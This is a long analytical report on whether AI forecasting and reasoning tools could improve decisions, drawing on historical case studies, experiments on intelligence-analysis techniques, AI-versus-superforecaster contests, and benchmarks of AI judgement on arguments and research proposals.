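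The British evidence suggests that leaders were willing to act on weak intelligence. *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004) reports that Lord Butler's committee found that when ministers began considering military action in March 2002, the intelligence was "insufficiently robust" to show that Iraq was breaking UN resolutions. That September, the government's public case still relied mainly on assessments that gave too much weight to questionable human sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). UN inspectors were back in Iraq by November 2002, and they were still working and asking for more time just before the invasion. If leaders had wanted above all to avoid a mistaken war, they could have waited for the inspectors to finish.

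### The July crisis of 1914

After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia, and Germany promised its support. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. About nine million soldiers died in the war, and the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires collapsed.

Some of the misjudgements were avoidable. German leaders hoped Britain would stay out, although their ambassador in London repeatedly warned that it probably wouldn't. When the British foreign secretary plainly said the same on 29 July, the German chancellor, who had been encouraging Austria-Hungary, began urging it to negotiate. His reversal is good evidence that a correct belief about Britain could have changed German policy. But it came a day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Russia ordered general mobilisation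 on 30 July.

Other leaders saw the danger and went ahead. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German army, predicted in late July that the coming war would ruin the culture of almost all of Europe for decades. He still pressed Austria-Hungary to mobilise, because he thought that war with Russia was inevitable and that Germany's chances would be worse once Russia finished rearming around 1917. His reasoning closely resembles Fearon's commitment problem, and a better forecast of Russian strength might only have reinforced it.

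Historians still disagree about how far the leaders of 1914 wanted to avoid war. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders had deliberately accepted the risk of a European war and had ambitions that only a war could satisfy. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), divided the responsibility among several governments that failed to see what they were bringing about. Better reasoning might have helped a great deal if Clark is right, but if Fischer is right, there would have been far fewer mistakes for it to correct.

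There was also little time to use it. Austria-Hungary waited until 23 July to send Serbia an ultimatum, and gave it 48 hours to answer. In the quiet weeks before that, most other governments didn't know how serious the situation was. Once they knew, they had only days, and every army feared losing the war if it mobilised last.

### Early warnings of COVID-19

Most governments had more time to respond to COVID-19. Chinese authorities withheld information at first, and police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. But on 20 January 2020 the authorities confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. Four days later, doctors reported that 6 of the first 41 hospital patients had died and about a third had needed intensive care. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January.

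In early 2020, many governments did little about Covid-19 for weeks. An independent review panel set up by the WHO called February a lost month, and Britain's official inquiry reached a similar judgement in 2025. Delay did so much harm because infections grew exponentially. If infections double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them by about five. The British inquiry cited a modelled estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The exact figure depends on the model, but governments could have done the basic arithmetic at the time.

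COVID-19 differs from the other cases because many governments faced it at once, so their responses can be compared. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korean officials met companies in late January to arrange mass testing and approved the first test on 4 February. Both governments had essentially the same public information as Britain and the United States, but they had recently dealt with other dangerous coronaviruses, Taiwan with SARS in 2003 and South Korea with MERS in 2015. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19.

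This comparison makes COVID-19 the strongest case here for better decisions, because it shows that some governments did act on the warnings. It is weaker evidence for the value of better forecasts, since Taiwan and South Korea seem to have been better equipped and more willing to act, not better informed. Their recent experience may have made an unfamiliar danger feel real enough to justify spending money and upsetting voters, as a good forecasting tool is supposed to do.

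### Ending the slave trade

Abolition tests the claim about moral reflection. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, but Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had written a protest against slavery in 1688 that appealed to the principle of treating others as one would wish to be treated. More than a century before the ban, a wise adviser could have told British leaders that slavery was wrong.

In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to end the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson travelled from port to port collecting evidence from sailors, and the campaigners published a diagram of the slave ship Brookes, with hundreds of people packed side by side. Most Britons had never seen a slave ship, so this was new to them. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with around 390,000 signatures, and many families stopped buying sugar that slaves had grown.

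The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled, and war with revolutionary France then made reform look dangerous. The abolitionists made progress again in 1806 with a law that stopped British ships from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. They presented it largely as a way to hurt Britain's enemies. The ban on the whole trade passed easily the following year.

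The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up the slave system because it had become less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that the trade was still profitable and the plantations still growing when Parliament acted. Given Drescher's evidence, self-interest is a poor explanation for the whole campaign, though it helps explain the timing. The campaigners were moved by moral argument, and they got Parliament to listen through organised pressure. Enslaved people added to that pressure, above all through the revolution that began in 1791 in the French colony that became Haiti.

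Better reasoning about the slave trade mainly affected people who had no stake in it. Liverpool's slave traders understood what they were doing better than anyone, and they lobbied against abolition to the end. This suggests that whether many bystanders use AI to reflect may matter more than whether the wrongdoers do.

### Comparing the answers

The table gives a judgement on each case. For the missile crisis, the outcome to avoid was nuclear war, which did not happen.

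| Case | Information available in time? | Leaders wanted to avoid the outcome? | Time to use better analysis? | Would they have listened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Yes, inside the CIA | Yes | Yes, about three months | Uncertain |
| Missile crisis, 1962 | Partly; nobody had detected the warheads | Yes | Yes, about a week in secret | Mostly yes |
| Challenger, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though only hours for the final decision | Doubtful |
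| Iraq, 2003 | The weakness of the evidence, but not the whole truth | They wanted to avoid error, but not clearly war | Yes | Doubtful |
| July 1914 | Partly | Disputed | Very little after 23 July | Some would have |
| COVID-19, early 2020 | Yes, by late January | Yes | Yes, several weeks | Some governments did |
| Slave trade, to 1807 | Yes | Traders and planters did not | Yes, decades | Only under organised pressure |

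Useful information existed in every case, and time was very short only in 1914 and on the night before the Challenger launch. The most common obstacle, shown in the last column, was that someone had seen the problem but had too little influence or met a leader with reasons to continue. This supports the earlier suggestion that adoption may limit these tools more than accuracy does. It also suggests that a tool should deliver its warnings to people who can stop a decision and have less to lose by stopping it.

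### Why failures are weak evidence

Most of these cases are famous because they ended badly. Someone who studies only disasters will nearly always find an ignored warning, but warnings are also common before decisions that turn out well. Suppose a government makes 1,000 risky decisions and 20 end in disaster. Experts gave a clear warning before 16 of the 20 disasters, but also before 294 of the 980 decisions that turned out well. A historian of the disasters would find that leaders had ignored a warning 80% of the time, but an official who heard a warning would have faced only a 16 in 310 chance of disaster, or about 5%. In early 2020, some officials remembered the swine flu of 2009, when critics accused health authorities of overreacting to a fairly mild pandemic.

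The Challenger engineers made a similar mistake when they looked only at flights with damage. To learn whether ignoring warnings leads to disaster, historians would also need to study cases where leaders ignored a warning and nothing happened, but hardly anyone writes books about those.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, with a different ending for each group, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People rated the ending they had heard as more likely, even when he asked them to judge as if they hadn't known it. They also rated the facts pointing to that ending as more relevant. Official inquiries face the same problem, and the WMD Commission called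 hindsight an "occupational hazard".

Lessons from one failure can also contribute to the next. American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and were shocked to learn how advanced and well hidden it was. That experience helps explain why, in 2002, they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. A tool that learned mainly from past disasters could overcorrect in the same way.

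Researchers can give some people a better method, let others work as usual, and compare their answers, but they cannot rerun the decisions of 1914 with better forecasts or the Challenger teleconference with a complete graph.

### Experiments with intelligence analysts

After the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failures over Iraq, US law required intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to protect analysts from their own biases. These techniques are a low-technology version of what AI reasoning tools are meant to do. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies promoted the techniques strongly but made little effort to check whether they worked.

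One of the best-known methods is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then adds up only the marks against each explanation and prefers the one with the lowest total. This is meant to stop people from looking only for support for their favourite theory, but it throws away useful evidence. If four facts strongly support explanation A and one counts strongly against it, while explanation B has almost no support and one mild objection, ACH ranks B first.

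In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use ACH or to work as they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to, using twelve facts about him and figures on how common each trait was in each tribe. The figures let the researchers compare the analysts' answers with calculated probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error.

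The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, since the man belonged to exactly one tribe. Their total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH made analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Simple arithmetic worked better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across all fifty analysts reduced the error by 61%. Part of that gain was mechanical, because the same treatment also reduced the error of random numbers. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the four tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers. Software can make both corrections without analysts having to change how they think.

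A test of fifty analysts on one artificial puzzle is limited evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 227 people, using evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Taken together, six experiments on ACH show little or no overall benefit to judgement, and perhaps some harm.

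More flexible methods have done better. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared a technique with a fixed order of steps, a more flexible one, and no technique, and found that the flexible one produced the best reasoning. In *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), groups of professional analysts wrote reports on an online platform. Their reports were better reasoned than those analysts produced with their usual tools, by 1.37 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average report from the platform would have beaten about 91% of those written with the usual tools.

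Both studies measured the quality of the reasoning, not whether the conclusions were true. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, official US standards for intelligence analysis rest on the assumption that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. The assumption is plausible, but the ACH results are a reason to test it separately for each new tool.

For the techniques to help, analysts also have to use them. In a survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, about a third said they never did, despite the legal requirement.

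## Forecasting contests between AI and people

Forecasting contests score predictions only against what happened, whereas most of the experiments with intelligence analysts graded how well people reasoned. The contests are therefore the most direct test of whether AI systems judge events better than people do.

### How scoring works

Many contests use the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The score is

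((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.047

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the third event had happened too, the forecaster's score would have been 0.313, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Squaring also makes honesty the best strategy. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, but 0.25 if they say 90%.

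Contests need many questions, or luck will decide them. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, compares those predictions with Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Across 16 races, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101 (lower is better), counting a still undecided race in Alaska as a Democratic win. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat, who won, a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave him 43%. If he had narrowly lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

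Tests on past events are quick to run, but the answers can leak to the model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe two ways this happens: the model may have learned the outcome in training, or the information it receives for the test may include something from after the forecast date. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench, a widely used test of AI forecasting, but its comparison used questions that had already resolved. In live contests, AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. The research group Epoch AI notes that no model can have seen those answers in training, though a model may still be able to see what other forecasters think.

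### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics such as share prices and economic figures. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Examples in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* include whether US authorities would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026, and whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute gives each half equal weight.

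In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and uses one model to combine forecasts from several others into a final probability. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%.

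AI systems had already caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of human-like skill because many of them concern one-off events. The institute also warned that the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily, so the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

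The superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later ones. The institute compares them by adjusting for how hard each question was, and accepts that this becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that continuously improving AI systems are being compared with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters in this comparison had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people on each question, when even its smallest commissions use 16 or more.

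Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point about working conditions is sound. ForecastBench supports the claim that AI matches hurried superforecasters working alone, and a well-run team would probably do better. The age of the baseline matters less, since there is little reason to think that people have become much better at forecasting since 2024, except by using AI. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

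### Whether market questions reward copying

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. An AI system could therefore get a decent score by repeating that price. Good Judgment pointed out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tests how much the scores show beyond copying the market. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 resolved market questions from the 2024 round, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's system scored −0.0220 on later questions.

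Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the fact that a few of so many entries will look good by luck. When tested on their own, both Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market. Dominus considers it fair to test them separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. But the test favors Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high score on many of the same questions.

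The published scores are scaled so that always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In August 2026, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Dominus calculates that someone who submitted the market price they saw would score about 70.9. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it.

For most AI systems, a respectable score on market questions isn't evidence of skill beyond reading the market price, though the best system probably adds something. About half of these questions are also nearly settled, with the price implying at least a 95% chance of one answer. Skill beyond reading the price matters for forecasting catastrophes because a new danger may have no market, or one with only a few traders.

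The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. But Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did no better than the market, while superforecasters beat it. According to its explanations, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The test covered one narrow subject, and Good Judgment had reason to choose a favourable example.

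### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus runs a contest where professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which keeps its human baseline current. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the contest held between January and April 2026, which involved 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared their combined forecasts with those of the professionals.

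Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. According to Metaculus, the bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If the professionals had given the actual outcome 80%, that average would correspond to the bots giving it 79%. The ends of the interval correspond to about 76% and 82%, so the contest can't show which team was better. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had found a gap of −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. In the same example, that gap would correspond to the bots giving the outcome 65% or 66%.

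Wilson published the next results on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and the gap had almost disappeared.

| Contest | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
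| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides. In July, Good Judgment could still say that Metaculus's professionals led every contest by a large margin, but both sets of results Metaculus has published since were near-ties.

The near-ties were between teams. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in summer four of them did. An official who consulted one system might therefore get a worse forecast than a good professional's. Adding more systems helps only if they are good, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

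Results are similar in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that people and bots enter as individuals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot came third in spring 2026 and another was leading the summer contest on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

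Even if AI only matches the best human forecasters, it makes forecasts of that accuracy far cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes asking a commercial system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8, cited 212 sources, and put the chance at 7%. Hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few institutions do it. AI's speed and low price make the on-demand forecasts in Forethought's design sketches realistic, at least for questions that someone has already made precise. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems still struggled to write good questions and sometimes assumed data that didn't exist.

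People disagree about whether AI will forecast much more accurately than humans. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that it won't for geopolitical events, because these depend heavily on chance and trained people are already near the limit of possible accuracy. If they are right, AI for epistemics will help mainly by giving many more decision-makers forecasts as good as those a few can already buy. Alexander expects the contests of the next year or two to settle the question.

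### Forecasts of AI progress

People deciding how to handle advanced AI most need to know what it will be able to do and when, but human forecasters have predicted this badly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

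The follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found the same bias with questions fixed in advance. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and paid them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. But both underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

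AI forecasters seem to share the problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. One miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but years of misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence.

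Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were close, while others were too low or too high. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median survey respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later revised this to about 75%.

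These records are a reason not to rely heavily on superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, such as the 1% that Forethought cites, to the extent that the risk comes from AI. They also suggest that forecasters who do well on elections and wars may not do as well on AI. Forecasters often start from how quickly things have changed in the past, which is usually wise but can fail badly when change accelerates.

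### Rare and distant events

Most contest questions are about ordinary events in the near future. Every scored question in Metaculus's spring contest had an answer by the end of May. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of those that have resolved were short-range. Good average accuracy can also hide important errors. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

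Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when they resolve quickly. Suppose there are 50 unrelated dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year. One forecaster correctly says 1% for each, and another says 0.1%. There is a 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% chance that no disaster happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better Brier score despite underestimating every danger tenfold. The first forecaster's expected lead would be twice the typical effect of luck only after about 2,000 such questions, and nobody could ever collect that many results for human extinction.

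Nobody can check a forecast about a distant event in time to use it. A second AI system gave an 8.8% chance that colds would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasts may all be wrong for the same reason. The two systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, verified by cryptographic monitoring of data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty, did not give up on it, because he thought these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admitted that he had rejected the AI forecasters the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views.

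### Forecasting what a decision would do

Someone choosing between policies needs forecasts of what will happen if they do X and what will happen if they don't, but only one of those forecasts can ever be checked. If a minister hears that the risk of a serious AI accident is 2% with a pause in development and 6% without one, and then orders the pause, nobody will find out whether the 6% was right.

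Even a forecast that resolves may be about the wrong question. Suppose a government can pause AI development, and usually does so when the signs are alarming but seldom otherwise.

| Signs | Situations | Government pauses in | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20 | 16 | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 80 | 4 | 1% | 2% |

Pausing lowers the risk in both rows. But an accurate forecaster who knew only whether the government had paused would put the risk at 24% after a pause and 4% without one, because most pauses happen in alarming situations. A minister who took those figures as advice would wrongly conclude that pausing raises the risk.

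One remedy is to forecast each row separately, which AI systems can do for many combinations of circumstances with little effort. This works only if the forecaster includes every circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something similar, but that nobody has studied how well it works.

He also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was improving but still behind top superforecasters. To measure causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see its effect. Real governments are more complicated than the game, but researchers could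 at least use it to test whether AI systems confuse what follows a decision with what the decision causes.

Randomised experiments show what effect an action has, because researchers compare similar groups with and without it. In work first circulated in 2024 and published in Nature in 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, for instance after reading different messages. In the 2024 version, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which was at least as accurate as human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that couldn't have been in the model's training data, so memory doesn't explain the success.

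A high correlation means that the model generally predicted larger effects for the treatments that had larger effects, but its predictions can still be too large or too small. If the true effects of three messages are 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the true effect. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that language models tend to overestimate effects in social science.

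Bansal and colleagues found the opposite bias in their own field. They asked five recent models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the performance of machine-learning systems, then compared the predictions with the actual results. The best model got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half the variation in results, and all five models underestimated large changes. A company could use such predictions to decide which experiments to run first, but a government considering a treaty has no comparable set of past trials for checking whether a model exaggerates or understates its effects.

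## Tests of AI judgement where no answer key exists

Election forecasts can be checked against the result, but no event will settle whether an ethical theory is correct. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls questions "conceptual" when nobody has realistic access to the answer or an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Strategy and research taste (the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing) are partly conceptual. They also depend on facts that people learn only years later, or never learn because nobody tried the alternative.

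Without an answer key, developers must train models on graders' approval, which can reward persuasion over accuracy. Suppose graders approve 80% of sound answers, 30% of clumsy wrong ones and 85% of polished wrong ones. A model trained on their approval would learn polish rather than soundness, and its rising scores would look like progress. Expert graders are harder to fool, but they disagree with each other, and nobody, as Wei Dai points out, has settled what good philosophical reasoning is. Researchers testing a model face the same problem, because they can measure only how closely it agrees with careful people.

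### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

People who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is a good one. Cooper and colleagues therefore rate arguments rather than conclusions. Their dataset pairs texts that defend a position with critiques of those texts. Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including whether its claims are correct and how central the point it attacks is to the original text, and then give it an overall score. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to see the dataset expanded.

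One argument is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of the argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, that all her beliefs, including her moral ones, are true. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in mid-2025, gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

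The first version of the dataset had 951 critiques, nearly all rated by Emery Cooper and some by up to five other people. To test how far experts agree, four to six of them separately rated the same 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. Cooper and colleagues asked raters to change a score only if they saw a reason to, not just because others disagreed. They measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, using a weighted gap on the 0-to-1 scale. The gaps ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. The best model at the time, GPT-5, had a gap of 0.169.

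The comparison slightly favours the experts, since their own ratings count towards the average. But in one case they largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which gives some support to the idea behind the dataset. Only three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One was about how compelling a thought experiment was, which is hard to resolve through discussion.

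Cooper also reduced her own gap from 0.123 to 0.077 by rechecking her ratings before the meetings. She could see the best AI judges' ratings then, but they seemed to help much less than the second look. This is one expert's impression of models from 2025, but it is a useful warning against crediting an AI tool with improvements that come from taking more time.

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI reports that a model's main score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. It adds that even an excellent judge would probably score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines this score with two other tests, weighting the critiques at 60% and each of the other tests at 20%.

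One of the other tests checks whether a model contradicts itself. For example, a model should never rate "fish feel pain and deserve legal rights" as more likely than "fish feel pain". This test needs no answer key, but a model could pass it by being consistently wrong. The remaining test covers decision theory, the study of rational choice. Its questions are about agents who face accurate predictions of their behaviour or copies of themselves. According to Epoch AI, the test's 407 scored questions have objectively correct answers, although decision theorists still disagree about some of the underlying theory.

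Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the decision theory questions right. No model came as close to the ceiling on the tests of arguments and consistency. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had been rising roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected scores on the critique test to start nearing their ceiling within about a year.

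Some of that rise might not reflect better judgement. In the 2025 version, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak and long ones by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognising who wrote a critique. The experts are also a small group with much in common. They include Finnveden, who made the argument about unforced errors that these tests bear on, and Linh Chi Nguyen, who judged the essay competition on wisdom.

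### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a judgement closer to a strategic decision: which of two AI safety projects is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

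At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, but when researchers were still strongly confident after discussing a set of proposals, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and found that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well techniques would work, and 21% from different views about what makes a project valuable.

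The final test keeps 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

That 60% is weak evidence of skill. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. If all 19 models had guessed randomly and independently, the best score would have averaged about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which luck explains less easily, but most of the other leading models didn't show the same pattern.

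Fable 5 did much worse on pairs where both proposals answered the same question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since it agreed on 60% overall, it must have agreed on only about four of the other 18. Models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Some models also changed their stated probability by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

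Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test has so few pairs that this difference may be luck, but the rerun gives no sign that generally stronger models are better judges of proposals.

The labels also have problems. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, an average of six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion under such conditions. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right. Because one model wrote all the proposals, the results may not apply to those that human researchers write.

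### Real work at a research organisation

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work instead of artificial questions. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, which no model met on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On a task about analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor.

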